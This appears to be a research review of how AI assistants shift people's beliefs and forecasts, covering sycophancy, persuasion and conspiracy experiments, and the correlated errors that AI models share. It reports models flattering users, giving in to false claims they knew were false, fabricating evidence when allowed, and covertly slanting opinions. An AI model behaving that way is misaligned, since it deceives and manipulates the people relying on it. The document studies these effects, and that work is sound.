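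An opinion on gun control has no outcome to check it against, so nobody can say whether the added certainty was justified. Much of the evidence on personal advice has the same limitation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, sycophantic replies about personal conflicts made participants more convinced that they were in the right, and participants trusted those replies more. The study shows how common sycophancy is in AI advice, but advice about personal conflicts is very different from forecasting.

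### Decisions with money at stake

The best evidence against the echo account comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave about 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, each with a choice of two directions. The tasks included dividing money, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings, and most paid according to what people decided. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

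The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push the two sides apart.

On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the chatbot, and their certainty rose by 0.14. These numbers measure different things, so we can't use them to judge whether certainty rose more than it should have. Errors probably shrank because even a one-sided chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. About 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning.

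In another condition, the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in the view they already leaned toward. The gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chatbot, but this more sycophantic version did push people toward overconfidence. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, it raised certainty more and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

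Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain likewise found that people rated explicitly sycophantic versions no higher than the default. People preferred validating chatbots in the political experiments, but there the alternative was a chatbot that opposed them. People seem to dislike being challenged, but they don't want much more agreement than they already get.

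### How readily current models agree

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy has not clearly risen since 2024. Tests with factual questions measure how much a model will agree with a user who is plainly wrong.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who insisted on a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, and made a new argument at every turn. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim as true. The figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct fact in its first reply.

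| Model | Within 5 replies | Within 10 | Within 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-reply figures are more relevant to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts on these false claims. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct fact in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, so the user was getting worse information than the model had.

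Most people state a belief once and don't argue. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put 12,165 yes-or-no questions to Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, with and without a line such as "I believe the answer is Yes". Stating a wrong belief lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. But models that had first answered "uncertain" often switched to the user's wrong answer, in up to 56.1% of cases for Qwen. Telling the models to judge independently made Qwen more accurate but did not help DeepSeek or Doubao.

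Agreeing with the user matters for forecasts because nobody knows the outcome yet. A model that would correct a user about a historical date may go along with the same user's guess about next year's election.

Direct measurements of probabilities are more reassuring, at least for one model. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities on three kinds of question, including how an unfinished conversation would end. They then added either the user's opinion or, as a control, a third person's, because a reasonable forecaster might treat anyone's view as some evidence.

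When the question was asked directly, the user's opinion shifted Claude Haiku 4.5's answer enough to turn 60% into about 64%, and roughly half of that shift also occurred when the opinion was a third person's. For a very small Llama model, the same calculation turns 60% into about 83%, almost entirely because the opinion was the user's. These figures are averages over three kinds of question, two of which concerned moral and cultural judgments, so the effect on forecasts alone may differ. A model whose estimate barely moves could still mislead people by choosing arguments that favor their views.

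### When agreement would divide a public

The advice-weight rule shows why the ordinary chatbot could be sycophantic and still bring people together. Suppose the assistant moves its answer a share s of the way from its own estimate to the user's belief, and the user gives that answer weight w. Then

new dispersion = (1 − w(1 − s))² × old dispersion

When s is 0, everyone gets the same answer and dispersion is multiplied by (1 − w)². If w is 0.5, that reduces dispersion to 25% of its original level. If the assistant instead moves its answer halfway toward each user's belief, dispersion falls only to 56%, and if it fully agrees with everyone, dispersion doesn't change. Under this rule, sycophancy can reduce or prevent convergence but can't move beliefs apart. Beliefs move apart when people treat the assistant's agreement as extra evidence and become more certain.

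Sycophancy should therefore make the public more confident and more divided, but no more accurate, on questions where people already take sides and the assistant has little to add. Whether a voter's preferred party will win a close election is a likely example. On a tax bill, the assistant usually has information the user lacks, so people on both sides will probably move toward the right answer even if the assistant flatters them.

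## How far AI conversations move opinions and factual beliefs

People often change their opinions noticeably after a 15-minute conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade them, and recent models are more persuasive than expert humans. Most of the experiments measure opinions on policy, so they show how far a conversation can move people but not whether it makes them better calibrated.

### When persuasion improves a belief

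Suppose someone gives an event a probability f, the evidence supports p, and a conversation raises their estimate by d. From the formula for the expected Brier score given earlier,

change in expected Brier score = (f + d − p)² − (f − p)² = d² − 2d(p − f)

The score improves only if the conversation moves the person's estimate toward p, the probability the evidence supports, and by less than twice the gap between them. Suppose someone says 40% when the evidence supports 55%. Raising their estimate by 13 points, about what a persuasive AI achieves in recent experiments on opinions, improves their score by 0.022, while lowering it by the same amount worsens the score by 0.056. If the AI argues for a randomly chosen side, the score worsens on average by the square of the shift, or 0.017. That is almost as large as the gap in score between superforecasters and the best AI model in October 2025.

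Persuasion researchers usually choose the side to be argued without regard to which one the evidence favours, because they want to know how far people can be moved in either direction. A large effect in such an experiment therefore doesn't show that beliefs have improved.

### AI against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In three of their experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

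| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had helped choose the proposals, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders.

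The AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

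An earlier, much larger experiment by the same group found a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

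Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A company or campaign doesn't need the largest model to get such effects. Having a second AI pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Methods that made the models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made their claims less accurate. The 2026 experiments suggest that people mostly can't spot the inaccurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

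People's beliefs seem to move by about the same amount whether or not the move takes them closer to p in the formula above. Whether the public benefits therefore depends on what the AI's owner or user has told it to argue and on how accurate its claims are. The researchers did not vary accuracy while holding everything else fixed, so a model restricted to true claims might still be less persuasive. Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested this directly.

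### Conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief for six of the seven versions tested.

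| Model | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Unlike policy opinions, these beliefs can be scored for accuracy. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, yet in the first experiment people gave them an average rating of 55 before the conversation. If we treat that rating as a probability and assume, for simplicity, that everyone starts at 55% on a false theory, their Brier score is 0.30. After the AI argues against the theory, their belief falls to about 43% and their score to 0.18. After it argues in favour, their belief rises to about 69% and their score to 0.47. At 43%, people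 who had heard the case against their theory still found it much too plausible.

Large changes of mind were more common in the right direction. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But when the AI promoted the theory, people rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more.

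An instruction to be truthful cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one largely intact. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI given this instruction was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, just as a sycophantic chatbot can.

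The seventh version, GPT-5.2, lowered belief by 14 points even when told to promote the theory, because it usually didn't follow the instruction. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% to 89% for the other three companies' models. The researchers had given all of them explicit permission to invent evidence, which an ordinary user asking about a conspiracy theory doesn't do. These figures therefore show what a company or propagandist could do with the models, but are little guide to what the models normally tell people.

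Hearing the case against a theory also reduced the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it, by 24 percentage points. The models that succeeded in promoting theories raised that proportion by at most 9 points, and those increases could have been due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave the same way on real social media, corrections would spread further than the false beliefs AI creates.

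### Political knowledge

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied people using chatbots for research, which is closer to ordinary use than having a chatbot argue with them. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics before and after the research, so the two topics a person had not researched served as a comparison.

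Researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and AI and search worked about equally well. On the statistical model's scale, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Using AI instead of search widened it by a further 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, so AI could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. People using AI finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those using search.

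In a separate trial with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed, and others used one instructed to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither version affected factual beliefs differently from the ordinary model. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. The most likely reason is that participants' task was to learn about a topic, and they could steer the conversation with their own questions. They were also judging specific factual statements, and arguments for a general position may have had little bearing on those.

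The models in this trial lacked the web search that current assistants have. Most search engines now show AI summaries, so a repeat of the trial would compare one form of AI with another. The seven-point agreement scale also can't measure calibration. Participants got better at telling true statements from false ones, which is closer to resolution.

### Warnings about election rumours

AI can also help people before they hear a false claim. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered American voters AI-written material in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some read an explanation of what was wrong with rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and the others read about unrelated voting topics. Everyone then read two real articles that made such claims, for example that thousands of non-citizens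 were registered in Nevada.

The warnings lowered confidence in the rumours, including rumours the warnings did not cover. They worked about as well in a plain article as in a chatbot conversation, but only a tenth of participants got the article, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. A page of text may be enough when someone needs a few specific facts, even if a conversation is better at changing a political opinion.

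Nearly all the claims scored in the rumour study and the conspiracy experiments were false, so anything that made people more doubtful in general would look like an improvement. Someone who stopped believing every report of an election problem would score very well but be badly calibrated about the true reports. Luettgau and colleagues avoided this problem by including true statements. Linegar and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis which found that warnings of this kind do help people separate reliable information from unreliable, so general suspicion probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

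*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The AI lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days but did not raise it. In the experiments described earlier, agreeable chatbots made people more certain. The difference may depend on how the AI tried to strengthen a view. Losing some certainty would benefit people who were overconfident to begin with.

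### How long the effects last

Most of a persuasive conversation's effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and his co-authors contacted 2,782 of their later participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

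Studies have tracked factual beliefs for shorter periods. The election warnings still reduced confidence in rumours one to three weeks later, after the result was known, although the rise in trust in elections had largely gone. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand that followed people for two months, talking to an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In the first two of the newer experiments, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief to 3 to 6 points below its starting level. That correction came immediately, so the results don't show how correction affects people who have believed a false claim for months.

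As the effect of an AI conversation fades, people move back from the accurate views they took from it as well as the mistaken ones. A poll taken the day after a persuasive campaign could also look quite different from one taken the following year.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The best test of persuasion in everyday use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

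Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. People were assigned to the groups at random, so differences between them can't explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from exposure, because economic policy seldom comes up when someone is rewriting an email or planning a meal. The 1-point effect is a fair estimate of how much a slanted general-purpose chatbot would move a typical user's view on one issue, but it doesn't measure how persuasive each covert argument was.

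Other evidence on ordinary answers is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue a side but had no detectable effect when they gave their normal informational answers. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, a voice assistant with no side to argue moved opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Assistants told to argue for one side moved them by 0.96 points, and those told to argue for the other moved them by 0.38. An assistant may therefore favor one side on some questions without anyone intending it.

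### From a conversation to a whole public

As in the earlier example of chatbots and search summaries, the effect on the average belief depends on both how many people the AI reaches and how far it moves them. If 5% of a population has a conversation that raises their support for a policy by 21 points, support in the whole population rises by 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. This case and the two below assume that the AI pushes everyone in the same direction and that the people reached respond like those in the experiment.

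| Example | Share reached | Change among them (points) | Change in the population (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly persuasive conversation | 5% | 21 | 1.05 |
| The same conversation, offered by text message | 1.7% | 21 | 0.36 |
| Covertly slanted assistant used by half the population | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |

The 1.7% is the share of targeted voters who replied to a campaign's AI chatbot in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Without further conversations, even the 1-point change in the top row would shrink to about 0.15 points if it faded as much as the opinion changes that Hackenburg and his co-authors followed up.

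The slanted assistant moves the public more than the text-message campaign does, even though it barely changes each user's beliefs. Rival campaigns would also partly cancel each other out in the average, while a popular assistant's slant would not. But if half of the people persuaded by rival campaigns move up 13 points and half move down 13 points, their average stays the same while their typical forecast gets worse by the 0.017 calculated earlier.

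Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on real elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a change of half a point or one point, which would be too small to distinguish from other polling errors.

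Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the AI figure must be the cost of reaching people.

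### Why laboratory effects may be too large or too small

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to have a long conversation with an AI instructed to persuade them. They often measure opinions minutes later, before participants hear opposing arguments. Participants may also not know what the AI is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people beforehand about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson could also reduce persuasion. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not had this effect, and someone running a covert campaign would be unlikely to disclose what they were doing.

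The experiments could also understate the effect. Nearly all of them test a single conversation, whereas people may return to the same assistant every day for years. Repetition could sustain or strengthen an effect, but nobody has tested this over more than a couple of months. People who choose to consult an assistant may also trust it more than paid volunteers do. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, although frequent AI users changed theirs less. Finally, people pass on what they learn, so a conversation could affect people who never took part in it.

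How far an assistant moves people's forecasts may depend most on the topic. Many people already have a view on immigration or taxes and have heard most of the arguments. But people often have no firm expectations about the economy, as Andre and colleagues pointed out, so they have little to set against an assistant's answer about next year's inflation rate. The 1-point effect of covert political argument could seriously underestimate an assistant's effect on such forecasts.

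## Errors that AI models share, and their effect on the average belief

The average of many people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates, because people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI assistant, or several assistants that make the same mistakes, less of the error cancels out. The average belief can then become less accurate even while the typical person's belief becomes more accurate.

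### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose N people give an event the probabilities b_1 to b_N, with mean m. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each person's error has two parts:

b_i − x = (b_i − m) + (m − x)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term, 2(b_i − m)(m − x), averages to zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

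(m − x)² = (1/N) Σ (b_i − x)² − (1/N) Σ (b_i − m)²

The squared error of the average belief equals the average squared error of individuals minus the dispersion of their beliefs. The squared error of the average belief is therefore never larger than the individual average, and it is smaller whenever individuals disagree.

As an example, five people give an event probabilities of 90%, 20%, 90%, 80% and 70%, and it happens. An AI assistant says 65%.

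| | Before asking | All move halfway to 65% | All adopt 65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average squared error of individuals | 0.158 | 0.1226 | 0.1225 |
| Dispersion | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Average belief | 70% | 67.5% | 65% |
| Squared error of the average belief | 0.090 | 0.1056 | 0.1225 |

If all five adopt the AI's answer, individual error falls by more than a fifth, but the error of the average belief rises by more than a third. The individual improvement comes entirely from the person who said 20%, since the other four were closer to the truth than the AI. If all five instead move halfway to the AI's answer, individual error falls just as much, and the error of the average belief rises only half as much.

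The average got worse because the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the five's own mean of 70%, not because their estimates lost dispersion. If all five had settled on 70%, dispersion would also have fallen to zero, but the error of the average would have stayed at 0.09. When everyone adopts the AI's answer in this example, any answer above about 60% reduces individual error, but only an answer above 70% improves the average belief.

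One event also can't show whether 65% was a bad estimate. If the event had not happened, adopting 65% would have reduced both errors. Over many such events, moving the average from 70% to 65% helps if they happen less than 67.5% of the time.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against using this identity to argue that a more diverse crowd is more accurate. The three quantities can't vary independently, so when people's estimates spread out, their individual errors usually change too. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested several statistical explanations of crowd accuracy on professional economic forecasts and found support for none of them. Douven notes that a wider spread in such data was associated with larger collective errors.

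### How one AI's errors enter the average

When everyone gives the AI the same advice weight, w, dispersion shrinks to (1 − w)² of its old value, as in the earlier examples. The error of the average belief becomes

new error = (1 − w) × old error + w × AI's error

Any bias in the AI's answers therefore enters the average with weight w. Asking more people doesn't reduce it, because they all have it.

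The table below shows how individual and shared errors change with w. An error is the gap between a person's estimate and the probability that the available evidence supports. People's own errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Advice weight | Typical error of one person (points) | Correlation between two people's errors | Typical error of the average of a million people (points) |
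| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The correlation determines how much averaging can help. If n people's errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

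independent forecasters whose individual errors are the same size.

| People | Effective number, r = 0.2 | Effective number, r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the limit on that number for panels of AI models. If the sources are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation r, the limit is 1/r, however many sources there are. At a correlation of 0.8 the limit is 1.25, so the average belief of a whole country would carry little more information than one person's belief.

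People's errors are correlated even without AI, because people read the same news and repeat one another's opinions. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people who saw others' predictions made more similar judgments, which can make the crowd less accurate. If the correlation without AI is 0.2, the average belief in the example above is typically off by 8.9 points.

In that case, an AI with a typical error of 10 points is less accurate than the average belief but can still improve it by making different mistakes. If everyone moves halfway toward the AI's estimate and its errors are unrelated to the public's, the typical error of the average falls from 8.9 to 6.7 points. If its errors are perfectly correlated with the public's shared errors, the typical error rises to 9.5 points. In this example, the average belief improves as long as that correlation is below about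 0.78.

### When less disagreement is no loss

People may also disagree because they know different things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two people each see the chosen coin land heads once, and each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. The best estimate from their combined evidence is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Someone who knows only their two answers can't tell which of these estimates is right.

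When they see different flips, the average of their beliefs is underconfident. After two heads, it is 67% when it should be 80%. After one head and one tail, it is 33% when it should be 0%, because the tail proves that the coin is fair. More generally, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0 and 100%.

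An AI that knew both flips could give everyone the right answer, which would remove all the dispersion and make the average belief perfectly calibrated. An assistant that gathers evidence from many sources could do something similar for the public. But if the AI knew only one flip and both people adopted its answer, the evidence from the other flip would be lost.

Forecasting researchers often correct an underconfident average by "extremizing" it, or pushing it toward 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a second reason to do this. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average toward 50%.

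How much to extremize depends on how much information people share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), averages from close collaborators need little extremizing and averages from widely different sources need a lot. In the coin example, doubling the odds turns 2/3 into 4/5, which is right if the two people saw different flips and overconfident if they saw the same one. A correction that works well for a public with varied sources could therefore make the average overconfident if much of that public starts relying on one assistant.

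*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes work showing that the average of several forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts when those tend to be overconfident. An assistant that made people's beliefs more alike without making them less overconfident would remove this benefit.

### Whether three AI models make the same mistakes

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI models share errors and whether those errors have reached human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well outdated, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". The models may have seen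 some of the outcomes in training, but the mean correlation was 0.78 without the 27% of questions where this seemed most likely.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion because of how Spiro measured error. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Imagine two people who guess independently and at random around 50%, with a variance of 0.04, on events of which half happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so

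correlation between their errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

The two guessers share no misjudgement at all, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than the models' errors.

Models with some skill could also produce Spiro's correlation of 0.77 without sharing any misjudgement. Suppose their forecasts scatter independently around the right probabilities, again with a variance of 0.04, and the events are uncertain enough that a forecaster who gave exactly the right probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.13. Each model would then score 0.17, within the 0.16 to 0.18 range of Spiro's models, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.13/0.17, or 0.76. Spiro's models may well share misjudgements, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

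Spiro compares this figure with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. The comparison is fair only if the human figures use the same measure on similar questions. That seems unlikely, because random guessers would score 0.86 on this measure.

The three models also appear less redundant when their forecasts are averaged. Spiro's published scores, biases and correlations imply that the models' average forecast would have had a Brier score of about 0.150. That is noticeably better than the mean of their individual scores, 0.175, and the best individual score, Claude's 0.161. The Metaculus community still did far better, at 0.084.

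The study contains better evidence of a shared error. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Chance is unlikely to explain biases this large over 568 questions. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of about 11 points.

### Whether the models' errors reached human forecasters

Spiro then looked for signs that ChatGPT had shifted the Metaculus community's predictions toward the models' answers. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's last prediction before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The predictions had moved somewhat toward the models' answers, but also toward the eventual outcomes.

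After allowing for the outcomes, Spiro estimated that the community moved 0.23 points toward the models for every 10 points of difference between the two. This could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points toward them. The test had only 23% power, so it would miss an effect of this size about three times in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect such an effect reliably, but the published standard error implies about 1,300.

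The test is weaker still because ChatGPT was only two months old on 1 February 2023, and the three models in the study did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, which were much less accurate than they were. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about how assistants affect the general public today.

Spiro's last test compared how much people and models overestimated the probability of events in each of five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the correlation between their errors was 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated the probability of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, although we would expect it to rise if people were picking up the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data, so consulting one may confirm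 a mistake that its user already makes.

That is plausible, since models learn largely from what people write, but with only five subject areas, the change in correlation could easily be chance. Shared outcomes may also matter. About three quarters of the questions came from before ChatGPT, and the models' pattern seems to combine both periods. If unusually few of the 16 early technology questions turned out "yes" by luck, people and models would both appear biased.

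### Shared errors in larger tests

Multiple-choice questions allow a better test, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong option in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% at random.

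More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. After allowing for accuracy and some other features, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. Switching to another company's assistant may therefore give people a less independent opinion than they expect.

There are possible explanations besides similar training. Some wrong options are tempting, and people answering independently would often choose them too. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answers. But if the models really are wrong in the same way, averaging won't cancel their errors, whatever the cause.

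Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Users usually don't know in advance which model is best, so beating it is a demanding standard for a vote.

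Panels of models that grade or label text sometimes outperform their best member and sometimes do worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model on one dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points less accurate on two others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed all of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a different family helped more than adding another prompt.

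### Whether asking several assistants helps

Averaging the forecasts of several models usually helps, though less than averaging those of the same number of independent forecasters would. The identity above implies that the averaged forecast's Brier score is always at least as good as the models' mean score, and that the size of the improvement depends on how much the models disagree.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested which forecasts are worth combining. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models, including one specially trained for forecasting. They scored 101 ways of combining five forecasts, with at most three from the same model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

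Scores in this test run from 0 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. Leaving out Grok 4 and choosing the best combination of the remaining models lowered the score by about 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other model, although Grok 4 was only third best by itself. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

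The gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no margins of error. They chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which tends to overstate its performance. The models worked from evidence gathered in advance, whereas assistants that run their own searches may find different material and disagree more.

Douven tested a larger group, asking 15 models about questions from the prediction market Manifold without letting them search the web. On the first 208 questions, the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.34. The simple average of their forecasts scored 0.266, slightly better than the best single model's 0.273. But some models may have known some of the answers from their training data. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the average forecast scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time.

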